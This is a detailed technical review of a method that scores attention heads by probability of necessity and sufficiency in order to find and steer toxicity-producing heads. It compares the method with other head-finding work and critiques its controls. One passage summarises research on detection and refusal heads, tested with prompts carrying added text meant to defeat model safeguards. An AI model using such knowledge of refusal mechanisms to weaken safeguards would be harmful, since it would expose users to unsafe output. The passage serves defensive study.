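The approximations can change the order of the heads as well as the scale of their scores, though a change of scale alone would not affect the ranking. The order can change because the theorem's bound is a product, while the PNS score is a sum. With two sentences, a head with $q$ values of 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.25 and a sum of 1. A head with values of 1.4 and 0.1 has a smaller product, 0.14, but a larger sum, 1.5. The omitted constant can also change the order, because it contains $\sigma^2$, which will differ between heads if each has its own regression.

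### Whether the conditions hold for attention heads

Wang and colleagues define PNS for a feature that is either 0 or 1, but a head's output is continuous. Wang and Jordan extend PNS to continuous values by comparing the actual output with other typical outputs, which step 2 replaces with a single average output.

The formula also cannot distinguish heads that promote toxicity from heads that suppress it. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels reverses the signs of $a$ and $b$, which leaves $a^2+2ab$ unchanged. Two heads could therefore have the same score even though removing one would make the model less toxic and removing the other more toxic.

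The assumption about common causes doesn't fit a transformer well, because attention heads affect one another. Later layers take as input what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph doesn't change its neighbours, even if they look alike. Some of the variation that the VAE attributes to the confounder $c$ may therefore be the effect of early heads on later ones. If an early head triggers toxicity through many later heads, $c$ could account for much of its influence and leave it with a low score.

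It is also unclear what the VAE receives as input. Wang and colleagues first describe it as compressing the outputs of all heads together, but their description of the scoring has it reconstruct the output of the single head under examination. For LLaMA-3-8B, the two designs would be very different:

| | All heads together | One head at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers compressed into 32, per token position | 131,072 | 128 |
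| Autoencoders needed | 1 | 1,024 |
| Can it identify influences shared between heads? | Yes, in principle | No, it only has data from one head |
| Can positivity hold? | Possibly | No |

Scoring reportedly takes about six seconds, which suggests the first design, because training 1,024 autoencoders would take longer. But the six seconds may not include training.

Positivity is a problem because the encoder calculates the confounder from the heads' own outputs. To learn what a head does while $c$ stays fixed, the regression needs sentences with the same $c$ but different outputs from that head. If $c$ depends on that head alone, each output can occur with only one value of $c$, which violates positivity. Wang and Jordan explain that positivity fails when a feature depends on all the data used to calculate the confounder. If the VAE uses all 1,024 heads, each head supplies only a small part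 of the input, so a head's output could vary while $c$ stays almost the same. Even then, positivity would fail if $c$ predicted the head's output perfectly.

Researchers have debated the same problem about the deconfounder, a method that Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2019. It estimates a hidden confounder from the many possible causes that the confounder affects. Wang and Jordan build on this work and cite Alexander D'Amour and others on its positivity problems. Wang and Jordan avoid part of the difficulty because their annotators label an image only by looking at it, so no hidden factor influences both the image and the label. They still need positivity to work out the effect of changing one feature.

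The penalty in CAUSAL-REP is meant to enforce positivity. It is the logarithm of the share of a feature's variation that the confounder does not explain, so it is −0.7 if the confounder explains half of the variation and −4.6 if it explains 99%. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of each head's output their confounder explains. A failure of positivity would not be detectable from the regression's coefficients, because a regression can still produce them by extrapolating to combinations that never occur.

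One can test pinpointability by measuring how uncertain the estimate of the confounder is for each data point. In a simulated example with 1,000 images of five pixels each, Wang and Jordan accepted a variance below 0.01 and acknowledged that the threshold was subjective. Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure.

The confounder might also include toxicity. The VAE doesn't use the labels, so nothing in its training keeps toxicity out of the 32 numbers. If many heads respond to toxic language, the VAE is likely to capture that shared pattern. The regression could then attribute to the confounder some of the information that the heads carry about toxicity, and the scores would depend partly on how the VAE happened to divide up the variation.

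Scoring heads separately can give a high score to a head that has no effect, even when the calculation works as intended. Wang and Jordan simulated a label that depended on one feature and added an imperfect copy of that feature. They could tell from the conditional PNS that the copy was spurious, but its unconditional bound rose as the copy became more accurate. In CausalDetox, a head that only mirrors an influential one could similarly get a high score.

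### Detecting toxicity and producing it

A head with a high score may only detect toxicity in the text the model reads, without helping to produce toxic text. Research on how chat models refuse harmful requests suggests that different heads can handle detection and response. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2025) distinguishes detection heads, which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, from refusal heads, which contribute to the model's tendency to reject them. A follow-up, *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026), defines both types mathematically.

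The researchers use pairs of prompts that are identical except for a small change, such as a request for instructions to make either a bomb or a model from everyday items. For each head, they measure the attention weight $A$ from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs. The detection score is the average difference between the two prompts:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{harmful}} - A_{\text{neutral}}\big]$$

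To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues look at the model's answers instead. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, subtract the average for the neutral prompt from the average for the harmful one, and take the mean over all pairs. This gives a refusal direction $d$ for each layer. If $o$ is the average vector that a head adds to the residual stream while the model answers a harmful prompt, the head's refusal score is

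$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[o^\top d\big]$$

A high $D$ means the head attends to the harmful word in the prompt. A high $R$ means that, while the model answers, the head pushes the residual stream in the direction associated with refusal. The PNS score is computed from the head's output, like $R$, but on text the model reads, like $D$.

The detection heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the refusal heads were in later ones. To test whether the two are connected, Chu and colleagues removed between 1% and 5% of all heads, starting with the highest detection scores, and measured how much the refusal heads still contributed. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution. Removing certain MLP neurons that also push towards refusal weakened it even more.

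Detection heads can therefore affect what a model writes, but in these models they make the text safer. Chu and colleagues amplified the detection heads, refusal heads and MLP neurons in six models, then tested them on harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the models' safeguards. The average share of safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. Amplifying any one group alone also helped. If detection heads like these have high PNS scores, removing them could make a chat model less likely to detect and avoid harmful content.

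This comparison is limited because refusing a dangerous request is a different task from continuing a sentence without insults. Chu and colleagues didn't test whether toxic language involves the same division between heads.

Detecting toxicity may also overlap with producing it, because a language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position, whether it is reading text or writing it. A head that helps to predict the next word of an insult while the model reads could also help to produce that word while it writes. Models also produce toxic text more often after toxic prompts, so recognising a hostile tone may be a step towards continuing it. The PNS score doesn't show whether a particular head helps to produce toxic text or only detects it.

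Recording the heads' activations while the model writes, and labelling the text it produces, would bring the score closer to CausalDetox's goal of finding the heads that produce toxic text. The score would still be a correlation, and only changing the heads could show that they cause the toxic text.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say they do not claim "full structural-equation causal identification of the language model" and present PNS as a criterion for selecting heads, assuming that a hidden common factor explains the heads' shared variation. They also warn that the selected heads may differ from the true causes if the VAE fails to capture the confounders. Elsewhere, they describe the selected heads as "causally responsible for toxic generation". The score alone can't support that description, and their direct evidence for it comes from masking the heads and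 measuring the toxicity of what the model writes.

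## Choosing the set of heads and what the search costs

Wang and colleagues change only the $K$ heads with the highest PNS scores. The ranking itself doesn't determine $K$. They use 36 heads for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 for Vicuna-7B and 5 for Mistral-7B, which is between 0.5% and 3.5% of a model with 1,024 heads. They call the result a minimal set, but taking the top $K$ cannot establish that the set is minimal.

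### How Wang and colleagues set K

To choose $K$, Wang and colleagues steered each model with different numbers of heads and compared the toxicity of the output. For LLaMA-3-8B, the mean toxicity scores were as follows, with the steering strength $\alpha$ (the multiplier that sets how hard they push each head) fixed at 5:

| Heads steered | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2985 | 0.4751 |
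| 18 | 0.2381 | 0.2630 | 0.3858 |
| 36 | 0.1829 | 0.2142 | 0.3644 |
| 72 | 0.1757 | 0.1451 | 0.3230 |

Toxicity is still falling at 72 heads, so these figures don't show a natural size for the set. Wang and colleagues stop at 36 to protect text quality. Part of the drop in toxicity may come from stronger steering, because every added head receives its own steering vector.

The pattern is less regular in the other models. On ParaDetox, Qwen-7B scores 0.4158 with 18 heads, 0.3811 with 36 and 0.4113 with 72. Vicuna-7B scores 0.3475 with 18 heads and 0.3580 with 36. These differences may be noise, since the reported uncertainty is about ±0.025. With Mistral-7B, 10 heads work worse than 5, and 18 heads make the text incoherent.

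Wang and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose $K$. If they chose it from the test results, the reported toxicity will be slightly too low. Their main result for Vicuna-7B on ToxiGen, 0.1391, matches the run with 36 heads, not the run with the stated 18, which scored 0.1444.

### What a minimal set is

A set of heads is minimal if switching it off has the desired effect and switching off only part of it does not. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use a condition of this kind from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which deals with why a particular outcome occurred. For attention heads, let $T(S)$ be the toxicity rate with the heads in set $S$ switched off, and let $t$ be the highest acceptable rate. Then $S$ is minimal if

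$$T(S) \le t \quad\text{and}\quad T(S') > t \ \text{ for every smaller set } S' \subset S$$

Without the second condition, the set of all 1,024 heads would probably qualify, because a model with no working heads could hardly write coherent toxic text.

Fully checking a set of 36 heads would require testing about 69 billion smaller sets. If switching off more heads never increases toxicity, 36 tests are enough, each switching off all but one head in the set. But some heads may suppress toxicity, and then this shortcut could give the wrong answer.

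Even the 36 tests would need a lot of data. Steering 36 heads lowers LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity score on ToxiGen by 0.0670, an average of 0.0019 per head, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of ±0.0035. Wang and colleagues didn't run such tests, and with this data they would have struggled to tell which heads were useful.

### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose a model writes toxic text on 30% of prompts. On two thirds of those prompts, either head A or head B is enough to cause it. On the remaining third, head C is the only cause.

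| Heads switched off | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A | 30% |
| B | 30% |
| C | 20% |
| A and C | 20% |
| A and B | 10% |
| A, B and C | 0% |

Switching off one head at a time would rank C first and show no effect from A or B, although together they account for twice as much toxic text as C. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that avoids this problem. It gives a cause a responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. On the prompts where A and B are both active, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

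PNS might rank heads A and B highly, but a head D that only copies A could score just as well. The top three could then be A, B and D, which would include a useless head and leave out C.

If a model produces toxic text only when two heads act together, the set may include both, even though switching off either one would prevent the toxic text. Reproducing it would take both heads, so the minimal set depends on whether the aim is to prevent toxic text or to reproduce it.

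PNS can also rank causes in the wrong order when one cause keeps another from acting. Urbaniak and colleagues give the example of a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass get one 90% of the time. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit.

- As a man with bad credit, she would have had a 4.5% chance of a loan ($0.9 \times 0.05$).
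- As a woman with good credit, she would have had an 18% chance ($0.2 \times 0.9$).
- As a man with good credit, she would have had a 90% chance.

With these chances, PNS is 0.18 for her credit and 0.045 for her gender, although the bank most likely never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score called probabilistic causal impact, which also accounts for what would happen if her gender changed while the result of the credit check stayed the same. This score is 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. PNS could make the same error with attention heads, scoring a later head above an early one that keeps it from acting.

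### Penalising larger sets

Larger sets need a penalty because changing more variables usually makes it easier to change the outcome. Urbaniak and colleagues build this penalty into their sampling, which draws sets at random and averages the results to avoid testing every possible set. If every set were equally likely, a typical draw from 1,024 heads would contain about 512, and it would be hard to tell what any one head contributed. One of their schemes therefore draws a size first, up to a chosen limit, and then a set of that size.

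Under this scheme, a given pair of heads is about 512 times less likely to be drawn than a given single head. To score whole sets, Urbaniak and colleagues multiply each set's effect by the probability of drawing it, so a pair scores lower than a single head with the same effect.

Searching for the highest score favours the smallest set of heads, but larger sets can also be minimal. If switching off head G would prevent toxic text, and so would switching off heads H and I together, both sets are minimal, but G scores higher. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that this search will miss sets like H and I.

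They also recommend repeating the analysis with a higher limit on set size. If the ranking of the variables stays the same, measuring each variable's effect separately is probably enough. If the ranking changes, the interactions matter. Trying several values of $K$ in CausalDetox doesn't test for interactions, because the ranking is the same for every $K$.

A simpler penalty would add a fixed amount to the toxicity score for each selected head, and the researcher would choose the $K$ with the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.001 per head, the total for LLaMA-3-8B is lowest at 36 heads on ToxiGen and 72 on the other two datasets. The penalty is arbitrary and ignores fluency, but to set it, the researcher has to state how much improvement justifies another head.

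Probabilistic causal impact would be difficult to apply to all 1,024 heads, so a researcher would first have to reduce them to a shortlist. In tests with a 60-minute limit, an exact search for causes ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method handled between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 it identified the right cause 85% of the time. These tests also used synthetic models much smaller than a language model.

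### Speed compared with linear probes

The main baseline in CausalDetox ranks heads by the accuracy of linear probes. This approach comes from inference-time intervention, a steering method that Kenneth Li and others developed to make models more truthful. Each head has its own probe, a logistic regression, so a model with 1,024 heads needs 1,024 probes.

Wang and colleagues report that the probes take about 27 seconds and PNS scoring about 6. They call this a sevenfold speedup, but the ratio is 4.5. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 27.5 and 5.5 seconds would give a ratio of only 5.

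Wang and colleagues also argue that the gap will widen in larger models because probing requires more computation as the number of heads grows. But PNS scoring also fits a regression for each head, so its computation should grow in the same way. PNS scoring may be faster because its linear regressions can be solved directly, whereas the probes' logistic regressions need repeated approximation. The hardware may also differ, since they specify a GPU only for PNS scoring.

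The saving of 21 seconds hardly matters in practice because both methods first need the recorded outputs of every head, which take about one GPU-hour to collect for each model and dataset. PNS scoring reduces the total time, including that hour, by 0.6%.

Choosing $K$ probably takes far more compute. Wang and colleagues report that their steering experiments took 3 to 8 GPU-hours, depending on the model and the number of heads. If that is the time for one setting, the six combinations of $K$ and $\alpha$ they tried for LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox took between 18 and 48 GPU-hours. PNS would be worth using if it found better heads, but its speed is not a good reason to prefer it.

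### Switching off heads and patching the best candidates

Neither probes nor PNS scores test what happens when a head changes. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, run such tests to find the heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a short record in the prompt. Their search has five steps:

1. They switch off each head in turn and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls.
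2. They test the 50 heads with the largest effects by activation patching, which means replacing a head's output on one prompt with its output on another.
3. They keep only heads that matter more for this task than for three control tasks, such as answering an arithmetic question.
4. They select up to 20 heads with the largest patching effects.
5. They discard heads that also respond to networking vocabulary when the prompt contains no record.

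For the patching step, they use two prompts with the same record. The task prompt requests the address, and the control prompt requests the category of the record. If $y$ is the start of the correct address, they calculate

$$N = \log p(y \mid \text{task}) - \log p(y \mid \text{task, with the head's output from control})$$

$$S = \log p(y \mid \text{control, with the head's output from task}) - \log p(y \mid \text{control})$$

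A high $N$ means the model needs the head's normal output to give the address. A high $S$ means this output makes the address more likely even when the prompt contains no request for it. Like PN and PS, $N$ and $S$ measure necessity and sufficiency, but they measure them as changes in log probability when the model is changed directly.

The search kept between 1 and 9 heads in each of five models, which had between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads each. A classifier trained on the outputs of the kept heads was at least 99.5% accurate at recognising prompts that required a network record to answer.

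Because this search tests heads separately, it could still miss A and B in the earlier example. Switching off either one alone has no effect, so neither is likely to reach the patching step.

### Switching off heads together

Kadir and colleagues check their results with a second, greedy search, which adds the best available head at each step and never reconsiders earlier choices. The candidates are the 30 heads that had the largest effects when switched off alone. The search switches off the most important one, then tests each remaining head together with those already chosen and adds the one that causes the largest further drop. It stops when the next head would add less than 5% of the first head's effect, or when the group has 10 heads.

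A greedy search can find some redundant heads. If switching off A alone has a modest effect, the search may add A to the group, and B's importance then becomes visible. But if A and B are fully interchangeable, as in the example, the search picks C and then stops because adding either A or B alone has no further effect, so it misses two thirds of the toxic text.

The group may also contain unnecessary heads, because a head added later can make an earlier one redundant. A researcher could check for this by switching each head in the group back on in turn.

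### Learning a gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $g$, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates to minimise

$$-\sum \log p(\text{target text} \mid \text{prompt}, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \log\frac{g}{1-g}$$

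The first term is smaller when the model predicts the target text well. The second term pushes the gates up if $\lambda$ is positive and down if it is negative. Nam and colleagues limit the second term's influence so that prediction matters more.

The gates are first trained with $\lambda = 0$, then trained further from that result in two separate runs, one with a positive $\lambda$ and one with a negative $\lambda$. If a gate stays open when pushed to close, its head helps with the task. If it stays closed when pushed to open, its head interferes. If the gate follows the push in both runs, its head is irrelevant. PNS scores cannot separate helpful heads from harmful ones in this way.

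Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the share of heads that helped varied widely between runs:

| Task | Helped in every run | Helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each perform the same task. In the earlier example, one run might keep A and another might keep B. If toxicity works like this, no single minimal set exists, and a method that returns only one set misses the others.

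Removing a set of heads that is sufficient for a behaviour may not stop the behaviour. In the example, A and C are sufficient to produce all the toxic text, but B still produces two thirds of it when they are switched off. A researcher would need to combine the sets from several runs or train the gates to prevent the behaviour.

In one version of their method, Nam and colleagues train the gates to preserve performance on one set of prompts and destroy it on another. In one test, they tried to stop a model from following written instructions while preserving its ability to learn from examples. On a task they had not used to train the gates, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. When they instead tried to preserve instruction following and stop the model from learning from examples, accuracy with instructions fell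 to 21%.

They didn't test toxicity, but the toxic and harmless sentences in PARATOX could serve as the two sets. The second result suggests that such training could also damage harmless text.

### Comparing the searches

The costs below are for a model with 1,024 heads. A run means processing one prompt once.

| Search | Changes the model's computation? | Accounts for joint effects? | Approximate cost |
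|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | No | No | 27 seconds after 1 GPU-hour of recording |
| PNS scores | No | No | 6 seconds after 1 GPU-hour of recording |
| Switching off single heads, then patching | Yes | No | 255,000 runs |
| Greedy search | Yes | Partly | Up to 30,600 runs after the first screening |
| Learned gates | Yes | Yes, but results vary | Minutes per model, repeated for several seeds |

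The figure of 255,000 runs is based on 200 prompts per test, the number Kadir and colleagues used. Switching off each head takes 204,800 runs, the control tasks for the best 50 heads take 30,000, and patching those heads in both directions takes 20,000. The greedy search tests at most 255 groups on 120 prompts each.

Searching for toxicity heads this way would take more compute, because measuring toxicity means generating a whole continuation and scoring it, whereas Kadir and colleagues only needed the probability of one token. Measuring how a change affects the probabilities of the toxic and harmless sentences in a pair would take less compute, but it would not show what the model writes on its own.

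Researchers could also combine the methods by using gates to shortlist heads for patching. Nam and colleagues found that heads identified by patching also tended to have high gate scores. They consider patching precise but likely to miss heads, and gates less precise but likely to miss fewer. PNS scores might also provide a shortlist, since a redundant head can score highly even if switching it off alone has no effect.

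## What masking and control experiments show

A high PNS score doesn't prove that a head helps to produce toxic text, so Wang and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring heads, removing their outputs from the computation. They repeated a steering experiment with random heads and with shuffled sentence pairs as well. Masking 36 heads lowered the toxicity score by about a sixth, which suggests that these heads contribute to toxic text as a group. No experiment tested whether the heads are sufficient to produce it.

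### Masking the highest-scoring heads

Wang and colleagues ran the masking test on LLaMA-3-8B with the ToxiGen sentences and no steering. They masked the top 6, 12, 24 and 36 heads by PNS score, then did the same with the heads whose linear probes were most accurate, keeping the sentences and generation settings the same throughout.

| Heads masked | Toxicity, PNS ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, PNS ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
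|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 0.2443 | 12.94 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 0.2577 | 14.01 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 0.2372 | 15.40 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 0.2392 | 16.09 | 30.53 |

With the PNS ranking, toxicity falls at every step, by 16.4% in total. The first six heads account for 42% of the fall, as expected if the highest-scoring heads matter most. With the probe ranking, toxicity is above its starting value at 12 heads and only 4.3% below it at 36, while perplexity more than doubles. The heads chosen with the probes seem to include some that are necessary for ordinary text.

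Wang and colleagues don't report the uncertainty of the masked results. The unmasked model's score has an uncertainty of ±0.0340, and masking 36 heads lowers the score by only slightly more, 0.0411. The steady decline is better evidence than any single value. If masking had no effect and the five values in the PNS column were independent noise, they would be in descending order once in 120 times.

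But general damage to the model could also cause a steady decline in toxicity, because a damaged model may write fewer recognisable insults. Perplexity rises by 24% when 36 PNS heads are masked, although Wang and colleagues describe it as near the baseline. They didn't test whether masking random sets of 36 heads lowers toxicity as much. The probe results are a partial substitute for that test. Masking the heads chosen by the probe damaged the model more but lowered toxicity less, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the PNS result.

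Masking 36 heads leaves the toxicity score at 84% of its original value. Some of the remaining score may come from harmless text that Detoxify misjudges, but the other heads and the MLPs can evidently produce much of the toxic text without the selected heads. Steering the same 36 heads lowers the score further, to 0.1829, so steering probably does more than remove their contribution. The masking test covers only one model and one dataset, so the result may not hold for others.

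### Steering random heads

The two control experiments used local steering, which builds a separate steering vector for each prompt from the sentence pairs most similar to it. Wang and colleagues used 256 pairs, steered 36 heads and set $\alpha$ to 5 in every condition:

| Heads steered | Toxicity | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2499 | | 13.01 |
| Random | 0.2446 | 2.1% | 14.85 |
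| Highest probe accuracy | 0.2041 | 18.3% | 14.23 |
| Highest PNS score | 0.1728 | 30.9% | 14.76 |
| Highest PNS score, shuffled pairs | 0.2482 | 0.7% | 16.38 |

The control with random heads shows that how well this kind of steering works depends on which 36 heads are steered. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation for the PNS result, because perplexity rose by about the same amount in both conditions while toxicity fell much further with the PNS heads.

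The comparison with random heads may still be unfair. The number of heads and $\alpha$ were the same, but the vectors may have had different lengths. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a head's steering vector is proportional to the difference between its outputs on non-toxic and toxic sentences. If that difference is 20 times larger for one head than for another, its vector is at least 20 times longer, unless the software rescales it. Heads with high PNS scores distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences, and most random heads probably don't, so the random heads may have been steered less strongly. The rise in perplexity suggests that steering them had some effect, but Wang and colleagues don't report the vector lengths, which would settle the matter. A vector optimised for the random heads might also work better than one calculated from average differences.

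The comparison with probe-selected heads is fairer because both methods choose heads that respond to toxicity. PNS heads gave a score 0.0313 lower, a difference slightly smaller than the uncertainty of the base model's score. Wang and colleagues give no uncertainty for these conditions and don't state how many random sets they drew. A random set of 36 heads contains on average 1.3 of the 36 PNS heads, so a single draw could be unusually good or bad.

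### Shuffling the sentence pairs

The other control was meant to test whether steering depends on pairing each toxic sentence with a harmless one of similar meaning. Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic partners among the 256 retrieved pairs before calculating the steering vector. If $h$ is a head's output, $k$ the number of pairs and $\pi$ a random reordering, the vector is

$$\Delta_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(h(\text{non-toxic}_{\pi(i)}) - h(\text{toxic}_i)\big)$$

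Toxicity returned almost to its starting value. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works because the paired sentences match in meaning.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because shuffling cannot change the average in the formula. Suppose a head outputs 1 and 3 on two harmless sentences and 5 and 9 on their toxic partners. The differences are −4 and −6, and their average is −5. If we swap the harmless sentences, the differences become −2 and −8, and the average is still −5.

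Normal local steering gives more weight to the pairs most similar to the prompt, whereas the shuffled formula weights all pairs equally. This could change the vector slightly, but it should not have removed nearly the whole effect, since even the unweighted average over the entire dataset lowers toxicity to 0.1829. The software may not have followed the formula. For example, if it had randomly swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels within pairs, most of the differences would have cancelled out. That would explain why toxicity didn't fall, but not why perplexity rose to 16.38.

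If the shuffled vector was about as long as the original, this control shows that the vector's direction matters and that disturbing the PNS heads is not enough to reduce toxicity. It provides no evidence about the pairing, though the pairs still help control for topic.

### Testing sufficiency

Masking tests necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher has to start with a harmless run and make it toxic by changing only the selected heads. With PARATOX, one could use activation patching to insert these heads' outputs from a toxic sentence while the model reads the harmless partner, then score the continuation. If $T$ is the average toxicity score in each condition, the share of the difference that the heads restore is

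$$\text{recovery} = \frac{T_{\text{inserted}} - T_{\text{harmless}}}{T_{\text{toxic}} - T_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A recovery of 0 would mean that inserting the outputs has no effect, and a recovery of 1 would mean that inserting them makes the model as toxic as the toxic sentence does. The partners often differ in length, so their tokens don't line up. The researcher could avoid this problem by inserting the outputs only at the last token of the prompt.

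Another test would keep the 36 selected heads working normally and replace the outputs of the other 988 with their averages. If the model still produced toxic text, this would be stronger evidence that those 36 heads are sufficient. But with the outputs of 96% of its heads replaced, the model would probably produce nothing coherent.

Wang and colleagues report neither test, although they describe the selected heads as necessary and sufficient. Their steering pushes the model towards harmless text, so it can show that changing these heads reduces toxicity but not that the heads can cause it. Reversing the steering vectors and applying them to harmless sentences would roughly test sufficiency without new data.

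Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, tested both necessity and sufficiency on a medical task. Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one token at a time, and the first letter indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the letter it wrote:

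$$\text{margin} = s_{\text{written}} - \log\sum_{\text{other tokens}} e^{s}$$

where $s$ is the score that the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

To test necessity, Saha Roy replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their averages over the summary and measured the share of the margin that disappeared. A share above 1 means the model no longer preferred the letter. To test sufficiency, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into another patient's summary, at a point where the model had written a different letter, and measured how much of the original preference returned. Recovery is scaled so that copying all 1,600 heads gives 1.

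Some heads affect almost any token, so Saha Roy also measured their effects at points in the text where the model was not choosing a code. This flagged 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, even though there was no decision to make. Saha Roy subtracted these general effects before ranking the heads, then compared the top of the ranking with random heads and with the bottom:

| Heads in the set | Necessity: top | Necessity: random | Necessity: bottom | Recovery: top | Recovery: random | Recovery: bottom |
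|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Saha Roy replaced the outputs of eight heads, 0.5% of the total, and this removed 62% of the preference. The same heads restored 67% of it in another patient's summary. Random sets of heads had almost no effect in either test.

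Removing the 100 bottom-ranked heads did nearly as much damage as removing the top 100, but copying the bottom 100 into another summary restored nothing. Saha Roy attributes the damage to heads in the bottom set with large general effects. A researcher who had only removed heads could have mistaken these for heads responsible for the decision, so both tests are useful. The same mistake is possible with toxicity, because the 36 heads that Wang and colleagues masked are 3.5% of the model, a larger share than Saha Roy's sets of 40.

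Diagnosis codes are easier to study than toxicity because the model selects each code at a known token. An insult may develop over several words, so a toxicity test has to score whole continuations, and its results would be noisier.

### When other parts of the model compensate

Masking can understate what a head normally does because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to continue with "Mary". Three heads help to write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed them, and the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in token scores, changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads compensated.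 Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The three main heads are mostly unnecessary by the definition of PN, since the model would usually have written the right name without them. They still contribute much to producing that name in the intact model. The 16.4% fall in toxicity could similarly understate how much the PNS heads normally contribute. For someone who only wants less toxic text, though, the result after compensation is what matters.

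Self-repair also makes some heads hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head that has no effect until other heads fail can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers only measure heads one at a time in the intact model. This limitation applies to masking single heads and to any score based on a head's activations in the intact model, including the PNS score.

Their method therefore measures each candidate head twice. If $S$ is the set of main heads, the score for a candidate $u$ is

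$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ in place}$$

A backup head scores high because removing it matters much more once the main heads are gone. An irrelevant head scores zero. Among 141 candidates, this score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. Wang and colleagues could apply this method by masking their 36 heads and then testing the other 988.

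Compensation can happen in at least two ways. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups that do more when the main heads are missing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) also describes negative heads, which normally make the name less likely but have a weaker effect without the main heads. Two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in that study. When ten heads are missing from the larger GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes about half of the repair to components other than the removed and negative heads. With twenty or more missing, those components contribute at least twice as much as the negative heads.

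Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in models of different sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, but removing a head still had a small, noticeable effect. A sensitive enough test will therefore often detect an effect from masking a head that matters. With an uncertainty of ±0.0340 in the toxicity score, small effects would be easy to miss.

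Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that removing a component switches backups on. They argue that much of the apparent repair comes from counterweights, parts of the model that oppose a signal even in normal operation. When the signal weakens, so does the opposition. They tested this on four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had to judge whether statements were true. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that supported the right answer and measured the contribution $E$ of parts of the model that come after it:

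$$E = \text{own contribution} + \gamma\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$. Ahmad and colleagues found that the relationship between contribution and signal was approximately linear. If a backup switched on only after the signal fell below some threshold, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 directions they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. They had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply to the rest of the model.

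Whichever explanation is right, masking can understate a head's contribution. The work on counterweights also shows that the result depends on what replaces the head's output. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no difference between the two types of prompt, and −1 is the signal from the opposite type. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 on a toxic sentence and 4 on its harmless partner. Replacing the output with the average, 5, removes the difference, so the strength is 0. Replacing it with zero gives a strength of −5, far beyond the −1 that the harmless sentence would produce. For a head whose outputs are 1 and −1, replacing the output with zero removes the difference.

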